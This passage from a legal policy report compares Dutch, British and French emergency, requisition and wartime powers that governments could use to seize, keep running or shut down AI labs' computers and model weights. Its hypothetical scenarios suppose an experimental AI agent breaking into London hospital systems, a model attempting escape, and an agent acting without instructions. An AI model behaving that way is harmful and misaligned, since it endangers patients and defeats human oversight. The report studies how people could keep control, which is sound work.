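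On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if it refused. Wingtech said it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). By then its shares had fallen more than 70% since the start of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

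The court-appointed officials are now asking investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia, possibly a majority. The officials deny planning to divide the company, but Wingtech claims that they themselves proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). The temporary measure was meant to hold the company together, but it may lead to a new owner for one half of it.

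### Are model weights "goods"?

Suppose Lab L were in Amsterdam instead of London, with the same American parent. The Dutch government learns that the parent plans to close the lab and delete the local copy of its model, which Dutch hospitals rely on. Could the minister use the Goods Availability Act?

The 1952 text defined goods as all things, "corporeal as well as incorporeal". The government of the day said it included incorporeal things to give the law the widest possible scope. Today Dutch law defines goods as physical objects and property rights. A file of weights is not a physical object, and lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a computer calculates them and no human author writes them. Weights are more likely to be protected as a trade secret, but it is unclear whether a trade secret counts as a property right.

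The minister could avoid the problem by applying the order to the servers, which are certainly goods. He could forbid Lab L to move them, erase them or change their use. The Nexperia order is also an untested precedent for protecting know-how and intellectual property.

The minister would find it harder to order a lab to provide computing services or access to a model, because the Act covers goods, not services. But he may forbid or order changes to how a good is used. If Lab L's servers already handle requests from hospitals, he could forbid changes to their use and argue that switching off the service is such a change. He could even try to order Lab L to run the hospitals' model on servers it now uses for research. Lab L would object that such an order forces it to provide a service under a law about property, and a court might well agree. The Nexperia case offers little guidance on this,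 because the minister never told the company whom to supply.

The Act is the wrong law for stopping a dangerous model, because its purpose is to keep goods available. An order to halt a training run or withdraw a chatbot would work against that purpose.

### Why a veto protects a factory better than a file

A veto over board decisions suits a company whose valuable property is hard to move. To take Nexperia's production out of Europe, its managers would have had to ship machines, close buildings and train new workers, which would have taken months and left plenty of evidence. An AI lab's model weights can be moved faster and with less evidence.

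| | Nexperia | Lab L in Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|
| What the state wants to keep | Factories, designs and skilled workers | A copy of the weights, code and researchers |
| Time needed to move it abroad | Months for the machines | Hours for the weights |
| What the owner already has elsewhere | Packaging plants in China | A complete copy of the model in California |
| What the company needs from abroad | Packaging, mostly in China | Computers for training, and each new model |
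| What customers have after a cut-off | Stocks of chips that still work | Nothing, unless a local copy keeps running |

An engineer can copy or delete weights without a board decision, so a veto alone would not keep Lab L's copy safe. The minister would have to block the parent's remote access, take charge of the passwords and store a backup where the parent could not reach it. The power to order alterations to a good might cover blocking remote access, since changing a server's access settings alters the server.

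The minister would also have to wait until his technicians had secured Lab L's servers before warning the American government, because the parent could otherwise disable the model within minutes. In 2025, by contrast, he told Britain and Germany on the day of the Nexperia order, partly so that they could help supervise the company's factories there, and informed Washington and Beijing almost immediately afterwards.

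A veto could still stop the parent from closing the Amsterdam office, dismissing the managers or selling the servers, but it could not stop the researchers from leaving or secure the next model. Nexperia's chips are old designs that customers will want for years, while a frontier model can fall behind within months, so even a perfectly secured copy would lose much of its value before a one-year order expired.

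The Enterprise Chamber could do more than the minister, because it could suspend directors loyal to the Californian parent and put Lab L's shares under management. It would need evidence of mismanagement and an application from someone entitled to make one. In Nexperia's case, directors applied. If Lab L's directors did not, the advocate general at the Amsterdam court could request an inquiry on grounds of public interest. Nexperia's chief executive allegedly moved assets to a company of his own, but a parent that openly closes an unprofitable subsidiary may be doing nothing improper.

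### How an owner or its government could retaliate

China's strongest leverage was the stage of production that took place in China. The United States would have several similar forms of leverage over a Dutch Lab L. The parent could stop sending code and money, withdraw licences for its software and offer the researchers jobs in California. Washington could restrict the sale of AI chips to the Netherlands or ban foreigners' access to the technology, as it did with Anthropic's models. The parent could also sue in American courts and seize Lab L's assets there, much as Wingtech did in Dongguan, or bring a claim under an investment treaty if one applied.

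These measures could take effect faster than the Chinese ban. Carmakers could keep working for a few weeks with the chips in their warehouses, but a hospital that uses a model over the internet can't stockpile its answers. If the service ran on the parent's servers, it would stop at once, and pressure on the minister to give in would start the same day.

Retaliation would also do some harm to the United States. American cloud companies earn a great deal in Europe, and American chip designers depend on ASML's machines, which the Dutch government could withhold. China's ban in 2025 similarly hurt carmakers with factories in China and a Chinese company's own subsidiary, but China imposed it anyway and got the Dutch order suspended within seven weeks.

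A Dutch version of Lab P would be much less exposed, because no one abroad could delete its weights or recall its managers. It could keep running its current model even if a foreign government delayed its next one.

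## British emergency powers: from the Civil Contingencies Act to the British Steel law

The Dutch minister gained his veto over Nexperia without declaring an emergency. A British minister who wanted Lab L's computers switched off would probably need emergency powers, because none of Britain's ordinary powers over companies clearly allows it.

Ministers could make emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, or ask Parliament to pass a new law within a day, as it did for British Steel in 2025. In a war they could also rely on the royal prerogative, the powers of the Crown that do not come from statute. In peacetime, only emergency regulations could plausibly get a lab's computers switched off the same day. But ministers have apparently never made any under the Act, so nobody knows how well they would work.

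### When a model counts as an emergency

The Act replaced a 1920 law that governments had used twelve times, always during industrial disputes. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat's official guide, *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, traces the new law to the fuel crisis and floods of 2000 and the 2001 outbreak of foot and mouth disease. The emergency powers are in Part 2 of the Act.

Under the Civil Contingencies Act, an emergency is an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. An event counts as threatening human welfare only if it may cause death, illness, injury, homelessness, damage to property, or disruption of health services, transport, communications, or supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel. The event can take place abroad, so an attack on British hospitals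 by an AI model in California would qualify.

It is less obvious that the definition covers a dangerous model that has not yet harmed anyone. Ministers could argue that it does, because the situation only has to threaten damage and the emergency can be "about to occur". If AISI found that Lab L's new model could break into hospital networks, and the lab intended to release it the next day, a minister could reasonably say that the situation threatened lives.

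If the release were six months away, the model would be just as dangerous, but a court would ask why the government had not gone to Parliament. If Lab L kept the model isolated and had no plans to release it, ministers would need evidence of some particular danger, such as an escape attempt by the model or foreign hackers inside the lab's network. A model's capacity to do great harm is probably not enough on its own, because by that standard every laboratory that stores a deadly virus would be a permanent emergency.

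Some serious misuse of AI might fall outside the Act's definition of an emergency. The definition does not mention espionage, so a model's theft of government secrets for a foreign state might not qualify in peacetime. British law counts serious disruption of an electronic system as terrorism only if it is done for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. An AI agent that attacked a system without anyone's instructions would not meet that test, but an attack that disrupted a hospital would not need to be terrorism to qualify as an emergency.

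### What emergency regulations could do to Lab L

Ministers must also be satisfied that new rules are necessary and urgent. Even if an existing law might be enough, they can still make regulations when relying on that law would risk serious delay, when it might not be effective enough, or when they can't find out quickly whether it applies. For example, it is unclear whether ministers could use a national security notice under surveillance law to switch off a model, and that uncertainty gives them a reason to use the Civil Contingencies Act.

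The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, at a meeting of the Privy Council. If arranging this would cause serious delay, the prime minister, a Secretary of State or the Treasury commissioners can make them instead. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, could not sign them because he is a minister of state.

Regulations can do almost anything that an Act of Parliament could do. They can ban activities, stop movement to or from a place, and requisition, confiscate or destroy property, "with or without compensation". They can override other statutes and let officials give orders by word of mouth. For Lab L, this means that ministers could:

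- send AISI's staff in to examine the model, whether or not the lab agreed;
- forbid the lab to run or train it;
- make network companies cut the connection between the London servers and California;
- requisition the computers and run them with the government's own engineers;
- delete the British copy of the weights.

Each measure must be appropriate and proportionate to the emergency. Deleting the weights would be hard to justify if unplugging the servers removed the danger. Ministers could in theory also take Lab L's shares, but they would struggle to justify owning the company when controlling its computers for a month would be enough.

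Under the Act, regulations also cannot impose military service or ban strikes, so ministers could not forbid a protest strike by Lab L's engineers. Nor can regulations change criminal procedure, the Human Rights Act or Part 2 itself. The maximum penalty they can set is three months in prison and a fine, which in England can be of any amount, and only magistrates can try the offence. This is a weak threat to executives who are in California and whose company is worth trillions, so the government would depend on officials and police physically switching off the machines.

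Regulations lapse after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers must lay them before Parliament as soon as is reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses have approved them. If Parliament is not due to sit within five days, it must be recalled within that time. Unusually, both Houses can also amend the regulations. Anything officials have already done under the regulations remains valid, so a later vote against them would not restore model weights that officials had deleted.

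Lab L could challenge the regulations in the High Court while they were in force. The Act treats them as secondary legislation for human rights purposes, so a court can annul them if they breach those rights.

### Why ministers did not use the Act in the pandemic

Covid-19 caused several of the harms listed in the Civil Contingencies Act, yet the government used other laws. Ministers imposed the lockdowns in England under a 1984 public health law, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act within a week in March 2020.

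Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, told MPs that according to legal advice the government had known about the virus too early for it to count as an emergency under the Act. That is a strange reading of the definition, which has no exception for foreseen dangers. It makes more sense as a point about necessity, since a government with time to pass a statute doesn't need emergency regulations. The 30-day limit was another drawback in a crisis that would last for months. The UK government's 2022 review of the Act still presents the emergency powers as a fallback for when existing powers are insufficient, and the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act (2004) Post-Implementation Review*, a call for views before the next review in 2027, describes them as a last resort.

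Some constitutional lawyers, including Clive Walker and Andrew Blick, criticised the decision because the Act would have given Parliament more control than the laws the government chose. The decision could also help a lab challenge emergency regulations. AI researchers have warned about loss of control for years, MPs debated a shutdown power in June 2026, and the government rejected one in September. Lab L's lawyers could therefore argue that ministers knew of the danger and chose not to legislate. A judge would be unlikely to accept this argument while a model was attacking hospitals. It would be much stronger against regulations that ministers made before any harm, based on a test result they had held for weeks.

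### The British Steel law

In April 2025 the Chinese company Jingye was preparing to close the country's last blast furnaces, at British Steel's plant in Scunthorpe. The government feared that the furnaces would run out of raw materials within weeks, and a blast furnace that cools down may never work again. On Friday 11 April ministers announced that they would recall Parliament the next day, when both Houses passed the *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025*. It came into force at once. According to American Legal Blogger's *UK passes emergency legislation to authorize public interest directions* (2025), Parliament had last responded to a crisis in an industry in this way with the bank rescues of 2008.

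The British Steel law lets a minister give a steel company a notice if its equipment in England seems at risk of going out of use and the minister considers that keeping it in use is in the public interest. The company and its directors must then follow the minister's directions on how to run the equipment, whom to appoint or employ, which contracts to sign and whom to pay. The minister can also forbid the company to start insolvency proceedings.

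If the company disobeys a direction, or the minister thinks it might, the minister can do anything the company could do to keep the equipment running. Officials can enter by force, hire staff and make anyone who deals with the company help them. The company or others in its group must repay the cost. Disobeying a direction carries up to two years in prison, and the same penalty applies if another company in the group tries to obstruct a direction. The minister can also seek an injunction. People who obey are protected from being sued for it, so a director in Scunthorpe could follow the minister's orders against the owner's wishes.

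The minister may set up a compensation scheme but does not have to. The Act has no expiry date, and Parliament does not vote on individual directions. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* criticises this as "disguised legislation". The lack of a vote is a serious weakness compared with the Civil Contingencies Act, under which both Houses must approve the rules within days. The paper also notes that the bill's text did not change at all on its way through Parliament. With only one afternoon to consider it, MPs probably could not have improved it much.

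The directions kept the furnaces going but didn't settle who would pay for the plant in the long run. According to a written answer published by UK Parliament before the nationalisation, the government had spent about £370 million on raw materials, wages and other running costs. Ministers were still seeking an agreement with Jingye at the time. They didn't reach one, and in July 2026 Parliament passed a second law, the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act, according to The News International's *UK government nationalizes British Steel, bringing company under public ownership* (2026).

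The state took ownership of British Steel on 16 July, 15 months after the first Act. An independent evaluation will decide whether Jingye receives any compensation (Kirka, 2026, *UK nationalizes Chinese-owned British Steel to protect nation's steelmaking capacity*). In August Jingye demanded payment for all its losses and accused the government of neglecting its obligations under international law (Arnoldi, 2026, *Chinese steelmaker Jingye warns UK government may deter more international investment*).

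### A similar law for an AI lab

The steel Act covers only the steel industry, so it cannot apply to Lab L, but Parliament could pass an equivalent for AI just as quickly. If the American parent wanted to close the London lab or cut off the hospitals that use its model, a minister could then order Lab L to keep the service running, pay its engineers and appoint new managers if the old ones refused.

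Under the steel Act, ministers can give directions only to keep equipment in continued and safe use. They can forbid a particular way of using it, but they cannot close the plant on the grounds that steelmaking is dangerous. Parliament would have to change the law's purpose before ministers could use it to stop a dangerous AI model.

The power to step into the company's place would also be less useful at a lab. At Scunthorpe the company controlled the furnaces, so a minister with the company's powers could run them. If Lab L's parent owns the weights and keeps the passwords in California, a minister acting in Lab L's place could do only what Lab L could do. An AI version of the Act would also have to override the parent's rights in Britain. It could make obstruction by the parent a crime, as the steel Act does, but the government would have trouble enforcing this against anyone who stayed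 in America. The government could more easily fine the parent and collect the money from its property in London.

The day's notice is a bigger problem, because Lab L's parent could delete the British copy of the weights or lock everyone in London out overnight, whereas Jingye could not have moved a blast furnace between Friday and Saturday. The government would be wise to freeze Lab L's servers with emergency regulations before it announced the recall of Parliament. The regulations would protect the copy for up to 30 days, and the new statute could take over from them. The situation would still have to meet the Civil Contingencies Act's definition of an emergency. Hospitals being about to lose an essential service probably would, but the closure of an ordinary research office would not.

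### The Crown's powers in war

In 1916 the War Office took over De Keyser's Royal Hotel in London as offices for the Royal Flying Corps. When the owners asked for compensation, the government replied that the Crown could take property in defence of the realm under the prerogative and owed them nothing as of right. In 1920 the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled against the government because a statute already governed the taking of land for defence and required payment. Where a statute regulates a power that also exists under the prerogative, the government has to follow the statute, including the conditions that protect the owner.

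The ruling could make it harder for a minister to take Lab L's computers in a war without asking Parliament. The Civil Contingencies Act covers war, allows requisition and requires Parliament's approval. Lab L would argue that ministers must use the Act and accept its conditions. The government could reply that the Act mentions the prerogative without abolishing it, and that emergency regulations were meant to add to it. No court appears to have decided between these readings.

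The government used the prerogative as recently as April 1982, when it requisitioned merchant ships two days after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, and it paid their owners. Neither country had formally declared war. But ships, hotels and oil tanks are physical things, and it is uncertain whether the Crown could use the same power to take a copy of a file or the right to run a model. As with the Dutch law, the government could avoid part of the problem by taking the servers.

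The other leading case concerned the Burmah Oil Company, whose installations near Rangoon British forces destroyed in 1942 so that the invading Japanese could not use them. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the destruction was lawful but that the Crown had to pay for it. The judges distinguished this from damage in the course of fighting, for which the Crown owes nothing. Parliament reversed the judgment with the War Damage Act 1965, which removed the common-law right to compensation for property that the Crown lawfully damages or destroys during a war, or when one is about to break out. The Act also applied to past cases, so Burmah Oil lost its right to compensation.

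The Act covers damage and destruction but not taking property for use. If the army wrecked Lab L's servers to stop an enemy from capturing the weights, the lab would have no claim at common law. If the Ministry of Defence took the servers and ran the model itself, the 1965 Act would not prevent a claim. (Human rights law may require payment in either case.)

The prerogative gives ministers much less power in peacetime. In 1987 the Court of Appeal recognised a prerogative power to keep the peace, but the case was about whether the Home Secretary could supply police forces with plastic bullets and tear gas. Using that power to seize a company's computers would extend it well beyond what the court considered.

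### The wartime statutes of 1939 and 1940

In the Second World War, ministers relied mainly on new statutes. Parliament passed the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act in a single day, 24 August 1939, ten days before Britain declared war. The Act let the government make whatever regulations it thought necessary for public safety, the defence of the realm or the conduct of the war. Under these regulations, officials could take possession of any property or business and set aside other statutes. The powers lasted one year unless Parliament extended them.

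Parliament passed a second Act on 22 May 1940, also in one day, as German forces advanced through France. It let the government require people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at its disposal. Officials could now direct workers to particular jobs, which the 1939 Act had not allowed.

In 1943 the government used the regulations to take over a technology company, Short Brothers, which built bombers and flying boats. It was dissatisfied with the firm's management, so it compulsorily acquired the shares and installed new managers. This is a closer precedent for a lab than the hotel or the oil tanks, because the state obtained a working business with its engineers and designs.

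Both Acts expired long ago, but Parliament could legally pass them again. A modern version could require Lab L's researchers to stay in their jobs, whereas emergency regulations could probably do so only for narrow tasks such as a safe shutdown. The European Convention on Human Rights restricts forced labour but makes an exception for work required in an emergency that threatens the life or well-being of the community. Researchers might not do good work under such an order, however. They might lack the motivation that the war gave the engineers at Short Brothers, and many might be foreigners who could leave the country.

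### Lab L's computers off by nightfall

Suppose on a weekday in late September an experimental agent from Lab L gets into the computers of several London hospitals. The agent is running on the lab's machines in London, some of them in a commercial data centre shared with other companies. Parliament is away for the party conferences, and the sun sets at about seven. The legal steps below are real, and the times are guesses.

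| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 08:00 | AISI tells ministers where the attack comes from. Hospitals are diverting ambulances. |
| 08:30 | The Secretary of State asks Lab L's directors to switch the machines off. They want approval from California, where it is half past midnight. |
| 09:30 | Government lawyers find no ordinary power that clearly lets a minister order a shutdown. Police officers set off for the lab. |
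| 10:30 | Ministers decide to make emergency regulations. |
| 11:00 | Lawyers draft a ban on running the agent and a power for officials to enter and disconnect the machines. They limit it to London and provide for an emergency coordinator, as the Act requires. |
| 14:30 | The Secretary of State signs, with a statement of why the regulations are necessary and proportionate and why they can't wait for the Privy Council. |
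| 15:00 | Officials deliver an order to Lab L. Its directors are now breaking the law if they refuse. |
| 16:00 | The parent's executives start work in California and tell their London lawyers to go to court. |
| 17:15 | A High Court judge hears both sides by video and declines to suspend the regulations. |
| 17:30 | Engineers in the shared data centre work out which machines belong to Lab L. |
| 18:40 | The last machine goes off. |

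On this timetable the government succeeds with 20 minutes to spare, but much could go wrong. If the regulations named only London and a copy of the agent was running in Manchester, the lawyers would have to start again. The engineers might need all night to find the right machines, or might turn off a server that holds hospital records. If another copy was running in the parent company's data centre in California, the attack would continue after dark, and the British government could only ask the US government and the parent company for help.

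The Speaker would then have to arrange for the Commons to meet within five days. If ministers laid the regulations before Parliament the next morning, both Houses would have until the end of the sixth day after that to approve them. MPs would be unlikely to vote to turn the machines back on while hospitals were still repairing the damage.

Parliament could not pass an urgent statute before the deadline. Even the vote on the steel law came the day after the announcement. The royal prerogative would help only if another country was behind the attack and the courts accepted that the attack amounted to war.

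In a variant of this scenario, the agent has attacked no one, but AISI's overnight tests show that it could, and Lab L refuses to pause its training. The lawyers might well spend the whole morning debating whether this is an emergency, and they would want to know how reliable the tests were and how the agent could get out. A cautious government might decide to recall Parliament instead of using emergency powers, in which case Lab L's computers would still be running the next day.

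### Would existing law be enough?

Once an AI model has started to do serious harm, emergency regulations could almost certainly authorise officials to switch off the British computers that run it. Alex Sobel, the MP behind the proposed shutdown clause, was therefore too pessimistic about the law when he told the Commons in June 2026 that Britain could not "pull the plug" in an AI emergency (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

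The police may not need the regulations, because they can enter a building without a warrant to save life or limb or to prevent serious damage to property. Lab L's directors might not have known that their agent was inside the hospitals' systems until the Secretary of State called at 08:30. If they leave it running after the call, they may be committing a computer crime through recklessness, and officers could seize the machines as evidence. Using these powers could save several hours, but they do not amount to a general power to close a lab, and the courts interpret the power to enter without a warrant quite narrowly.

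When the government rejected a kill switch in September, the Cabinet Office said that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reports in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It argued that a block inside Britain would do little if the same models were available or under development elsewhere, according to a BBC report summarised in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). The government did not say it was rejecting the switch because existing law was sufficient. Its objection applies just as much to emergency regulations, but it is weaker when the agent is running on British machines, as in the example.

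The practical case against relying on general powers is stronger than the legal one. Nobody has tested the Act's definition in court, and the government's own lawyers read it cautiously in 2020. In practice, officials who had never made emergency regulations would have to write them in a few hours, for a technology few of them understand. They would also lack the equipment, secure lines and rehearsals that Sobel's clause would have required of data centres. On 12 October 2026, a month after the government rejected the kill switch, Narayan told Parliament that it was taking the "first steps" towards a plan for incidents in which AI agents cause serious harm.

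Ministers could fix much of this without a new statute. They could draft the regulations in advance, agree on contacts with the labs and rehearse a shutdown with them. The Civil Contingencies Act also lets a Secretary of State add to the list of services whose disruption counts as a threat to human welfare, if both Houses approve. Adding important computer systems would remove some of the doubt about whether attacks that don't affect hospitals, money or communications count.

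Better drafting would not settle what to do about a model that has harmed no one. The Civil Contingencies Act leaves ministers to judge whether the threat is serious and urgent enough, and the first judge to review their decision would have no earlier case to follow. If Parliament wants ministers to be able to stop a training run because of a test result, it would do better to specify before an emergency how dangerous the result must be and who checks it.

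## Requisition and states of emergency in France and Germany

France's general emergency powers, unlike Britain's, have recently been tested in court. On 14 May 2024 the French prime minister blocked TikTok throughout New Caledonia, a French territory in the Pacific, although no statute gave him that power. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, annulled the block in April 2025 but accepted that a prime minister may sometimes cut off an online service without a statute.

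French law also lets the government requisition a company's computers, services and staff by decree. The German government usually needs a parliamentary vote to use comparable defence laws. But in 2022, a German minister took control of a Russian-owned gas company in a single day without a vote in parliament.

### The TikTok block

Riots broke out in New Caledonia on 13 May 2024 over a plan to change who could vote in local elections. Several people died in the next two days, armed groups put up roadblocks, and prisoners in Nouméa mutinied. The French prime minister concluded that TikTok was spreading calls to violence and making it harder to restore order, and had it blocked in the territory from 15 May. The territory's post and telecoms office helped carry out the block. A state of emergency began the same day and ended 12 days later, but the block lasted until 29 May.

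Under the state of emergency law of 1955, the interior minister can cut off an online service that incites or glorifies terrorism. That power did not apply to the riots, so the prime minister relied on "exceptional circumstances", a doctrine that dates from the First World War, as heise online's *Without a law* explains. The doctrine lets the government exceed its normal powers when very serious events make it impossible to act within the ordinary rules.

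Two campaign groups, the Ligue des droits de l'homme and La Quadrature du Net, and three individuals challenged the block. An urgent applications judge refused to suspend it because, according to the Conseil d'État's *TikTok in New Caledonia*, the challengers had not shown that the block had immediate and concrete consequences for them. The final ruling came ten months after TikTok was restored.

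In that ruling, the Conseil d'État (2025) rejected the argument that the 1955 law allowed blocking only for terrorism. It also rejected the argument that human rights law requires a statute for any limit on free expression, finding that the courts' long-standing case law on exceptional circumstances made such measures foreseeable enough. But it found the block disproportionate because the prime minister had cut off the whole service for as long as the unrest continued, without making the block depend on whether a milder measure was possible.

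The court would allow a complete block only under these conditions:

- exceptional circumstances make it indispensable;
- it is temporary;
- no milder technical measure, such as disabling some of the app's features, is immediately available;
- it lasts no longer than the authorities need to find such a measure and put it into effect.

The ruling was a limited defeat for the government. A block of a few days would probably have been lawful if it had come with an end date and a promise to work with TikTok on a milder measure. The state had to pay €3,000 in costs to each of the three sets of challengers, an amount that is unlikely to deter a future prime minister.

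If Lab P's public service were helping attackers break into hospitals, the prime minister could try to use the same doctrine to switch it off. But Lab P might be able to disable the dangerous function within hours, and the government would then have to let the rest of the service resume. If the government instead tried to stop a training run, Lab P would have to rely on its property rights and its freedom to do business, because a training run has no users whose free expression a court would need to protect. In either case, the government would have to show that no ordinary or emergency statute was adequate, which would be difficult because France has so many.

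### French powers in a crisis

| Power | Condition | Who decides | Parliament's vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefect's requisition | Urgent threat to public order, health or safety | Prefect, the state's local representative | None |
| Requisition against a threat to the nation | Present or foreseeable threat to essential activities, the population, the territory or the institutions, or one that triggers defence commitments | President and ministers | None |
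| Urgent defence requisition | Urgency, and the interests of national defence | Prime minister | None |
| National security alert | Serious and current threat to national security, or one that triggers defence commitments or rapid troop deployment | President and ministers | After two months |
| State of emergency | Imminent danger from serious public disorder, or a public disaster | President and ministers | After 12 days |
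| State of siege | Imminent danger from foreign war or armed insurrection | President and ministers | After 12 days |
| Article 16 of the Constitution | Grave and immediate threat to the nation, and constitutional bodies unable to function normally | President | None |

Where the table lists the president and ministers, they act by decree in the Council of Ministers. The Council can meet at very short notice, as it did on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, when it declared a state of emergency.

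The prefect's power is the most ordinary. It lets a prefect requisition any property or service, and order any other useful measure, until the threat to public order has passed. Prefects used it against strikers during the 2023 pension protests (Dupont, 2024, *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense*). If an agent on Lab P's machines were attacking hospitals, the prefect of police in Paris could probably order the data centre to disconnect the machines that same morning. Lab P could ask an administrative judge to suspend the order, and the judge should rule within 48 hours under the procedure for fundamental freedoms.

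### Requisition under the Defence Code

France rewrote the requisition rules in its Defence Code in 2023. The old rules dated largely from 1877 and 1938, and some had become absurd, such as soldiers' right to heating and lighting in the homes where they stayed. Governments had rarely used the power to requisition for the nation's general needs. Dupont lists five decrees since 1959, which covered the attempted putsch by French generals in 1961, airlines and ships' crews during the Gulf crisis of 1991, evacuation flights from Ivory Coast in 2004, and helicopters to fight forest fires in 2022.

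The new text, as adopted by the Sénat, France's upper house, lets the Council of Ministers requisition any person, company, property or service needed to counter a threat to the nation, even one that is only "foreseeable". LFI-NUPES, a left-wing group in the National Assembly, proposed requiring parliament's approval for requisitions based on a foreseeable threat, but the adopted text does not include this requirement.

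The prime minister, acting alone, can also order a requisition when the matter is urgent and the interests of national defence justify it, even if nothing threatens the life of the nation. Dupont cites an example from the parliamentary debates, the recovery of a damaged military aircraft from the sea.

Both kinds of requisition must be strictly proportionate, and the government may use them only if no other adequate means is available in time. Officials must normally try to reach an agreement first. They must end the requisition as soon as they no longer need it. An official who carries out an illegal requisition commits a crime.

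The state pays the normal commercial price for a service that the company usually sells. Otherwise it covers only material costs that are direct and certain. It must also compensate for material damage that results directly from the requisition, unless the company caused it.

Anyone who refuses to comply faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €500,000. French criminal law generally multiplies fines by five for companies, which makes €2.5 million, a small sum for a large lab. But the authorities can also carry out the order themselves, which is a more effective power than the European Commission has when a lab ignores a request under the AI Act.

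Before a requisition, the Council of Ministers can freeze movable property for up to 15 days and renew the freeze once. The owner must be able to produce the property in the same place and condition. For up to five days a year, ministers can also test the people, property and services they might requisition, if they give 15 days' notice and pay compensation. They could therefore rehearse a shutdown with Lab P before any emergency, which British ministers can do only if the lab agrees.

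### Lab P's computers, weights and engineers

Lab P's data centre is easy to requisition. If the army urgently needed computing power to plan an evacuation, the prime minister could order Lab P to provide it. The government would have to show that it could not rent enough elsewhere in time, and it would pay the market rate if Lab P normally rents out computers.

French requisition covers services as well as property, so the weights raise fewer legal problems than under the Dutch law used against Nexperia. A requisitioned company must make all its staff and assets available and perform the services the authorities demand. The government could therefore order Lab P to run its unpublished model for hospitals or the army without settling whether a file of weights counts as property.

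Keeping the weights would be much harder to justify. Requisition is temporary, and the text has no provision for the state to keep a copy afterwards. If officials copied the model onto a military server, Lab P could demand that they delete it when the need ended, but it would have trouble checking that no copies remained.

The French government can requisition Lab P's engineers themselves, according to their skills. This power covers anyone present in France, whatever their nationality, and French citizens who live abroad. In theory, the government could therefore summon a French researcher from a lab in California, though it could hardly punish a refusal unless the researcher returned to France.

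Requisition is better suited to using a lab than to stopping it. The Code covers property and services "necessary" to counter a threat. If an agent is attacking hospitals, the government can argue that it needs control of the machines to turn them off. If Lab P has only trained a model that could attack hospitals, the government can rely on the word "foreseeable", and would probably have a stronger case than British ministers in the same position. It would still have to explain why it needed to take the machines when an order to keep the model offline might be enough.

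If Lab L were a French company in Paris with a parent company in California, the government could requisition the Paris company, its staff and its copy of the weights. The rules cover companies with their registered office in France, so they would not apply to the parent or its data centres.

### The alert regime and defence suppliers

The French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026), which revised the military planning law, created the national security alert. In March, the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, had explained that existing regimes were unsuitable because mobilisation is meant for a situation close to war and the state of emergency focuses on public order. The alert is meant mainly for a major war near Europe in which French forces take part while an enemy tries to disrupt life in France.

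During an alert, the government can designate companies whose disruption could seriously harm the economy, society or national security. It can require authorisation, after a background check, for access to their premises and systems, including remote access. The companies must report without delay any incident that could interrupt their work.

If hospitals and power companies depended on Lab P, the government could designate it and tighten control over who could log in to its servers. This power would matter more for Lab L in Paris, because the authorities might be able to use it to keep its parent company's engineers in California out of the French systems.

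Otherwise the alert mostly relaxes rules for the authorities. They can buy equipment and build military facilities with fewer formalities. They can depart from some French regulations, including those on exports and electronic communications, but not from statutes. The alert gives them no express power to halt a training run or withdraw a model. Each measure must be necessary to answer the threat, and parliament must be informed of it immediately.

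Other parts of the law apply in normal times to companies with defence contracts. If Lab P supplied the armed forces, as Mistral does, the state could appoint a government commissioner to it. The commissioner attends board meetings but, unlike the Dutch minister at Nexperia, has no veto. The commissioner can also demand technical and financial information needed to check, for example, whether the company can keep meeting the state's needs. A company that refuses to provide it risks a fine of up to 1% of turnover, capped at €150,000.

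Since 2023, the ministry has also been able to order a defence supplier to fulfil its military contract before most of its other work. If Lab P had too few chips to serve everyone, it might have to make its banking customers wait. This would give the armed forces much of what they could get from a requisition, without having to show a threat to the nation.

From January 2027, specialists with critical knowledge who work in restricted scientific zones will have to tell a minister before they take a job with a foreign employer, for up to five years after they leave. Jobs with employers controlled from within the EU are generally exempt. The minister can object if the move risks exposing knowledge that terrorists or builders of weapons of mass destruction could misuse. Most of Lab P's engineers would be free to leave for California unless the lab had a restricted zone.

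### The state of emergency, the state of siege and Article 16

If France declared a state of emergency over a dangerous AI system, the authorities would gain powers mainly over people and public places. They could restrict movement, close places open to the public and put people under house arrest. An attack that crippled hospitals across France could well count as a public disaster, which is one of the grounds for declaring a state of emergency, but the 1955 law that governs these powers contains no general power to turn off a company's computers.

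Searches would be the most useful power against Lab P. If the decree allows them, officials can search premises by day or night without waiting for a criminal case. The wording quoted by the Conseil constitutionnel, the constitutional court, requires serious reasons to think that a person whose behaviour threatens security or public order frequents the place. Officials would therefore need to suspect a person, perhaps an engineer who was helping the attackers, rather than a model. They can copy computer data relating to that threat, but they need an administrative judge's authorisation to use it. They could not use such a search simply to obtain a valuable model for the state.

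Under a state of siege, the armed forces can take over police powers from the civilian authorities. They can search homes and ban publications and meetings that threaten public order. No government has declared one since the Fifth Republic began in 1958. Declaring one would make sense if a lab's city were under attack, but soldiers would add little if Lab P's problem were a faulty agent.

Article 16 of the French constitution gives the president almost unlimited power to take the measures that circumstances require. The president can use it only when there is a grave and immediate threat to the institutions, the nation's independence, its territory or its international commitments, and the constitutional authorities cannot function normally. The president must first consult the prime minister, the presidents of both houses of parliament and the Constitutional Council. Charles de Gaulle used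 the power once, after the attempted putsch of 1961, and kept it for five months.

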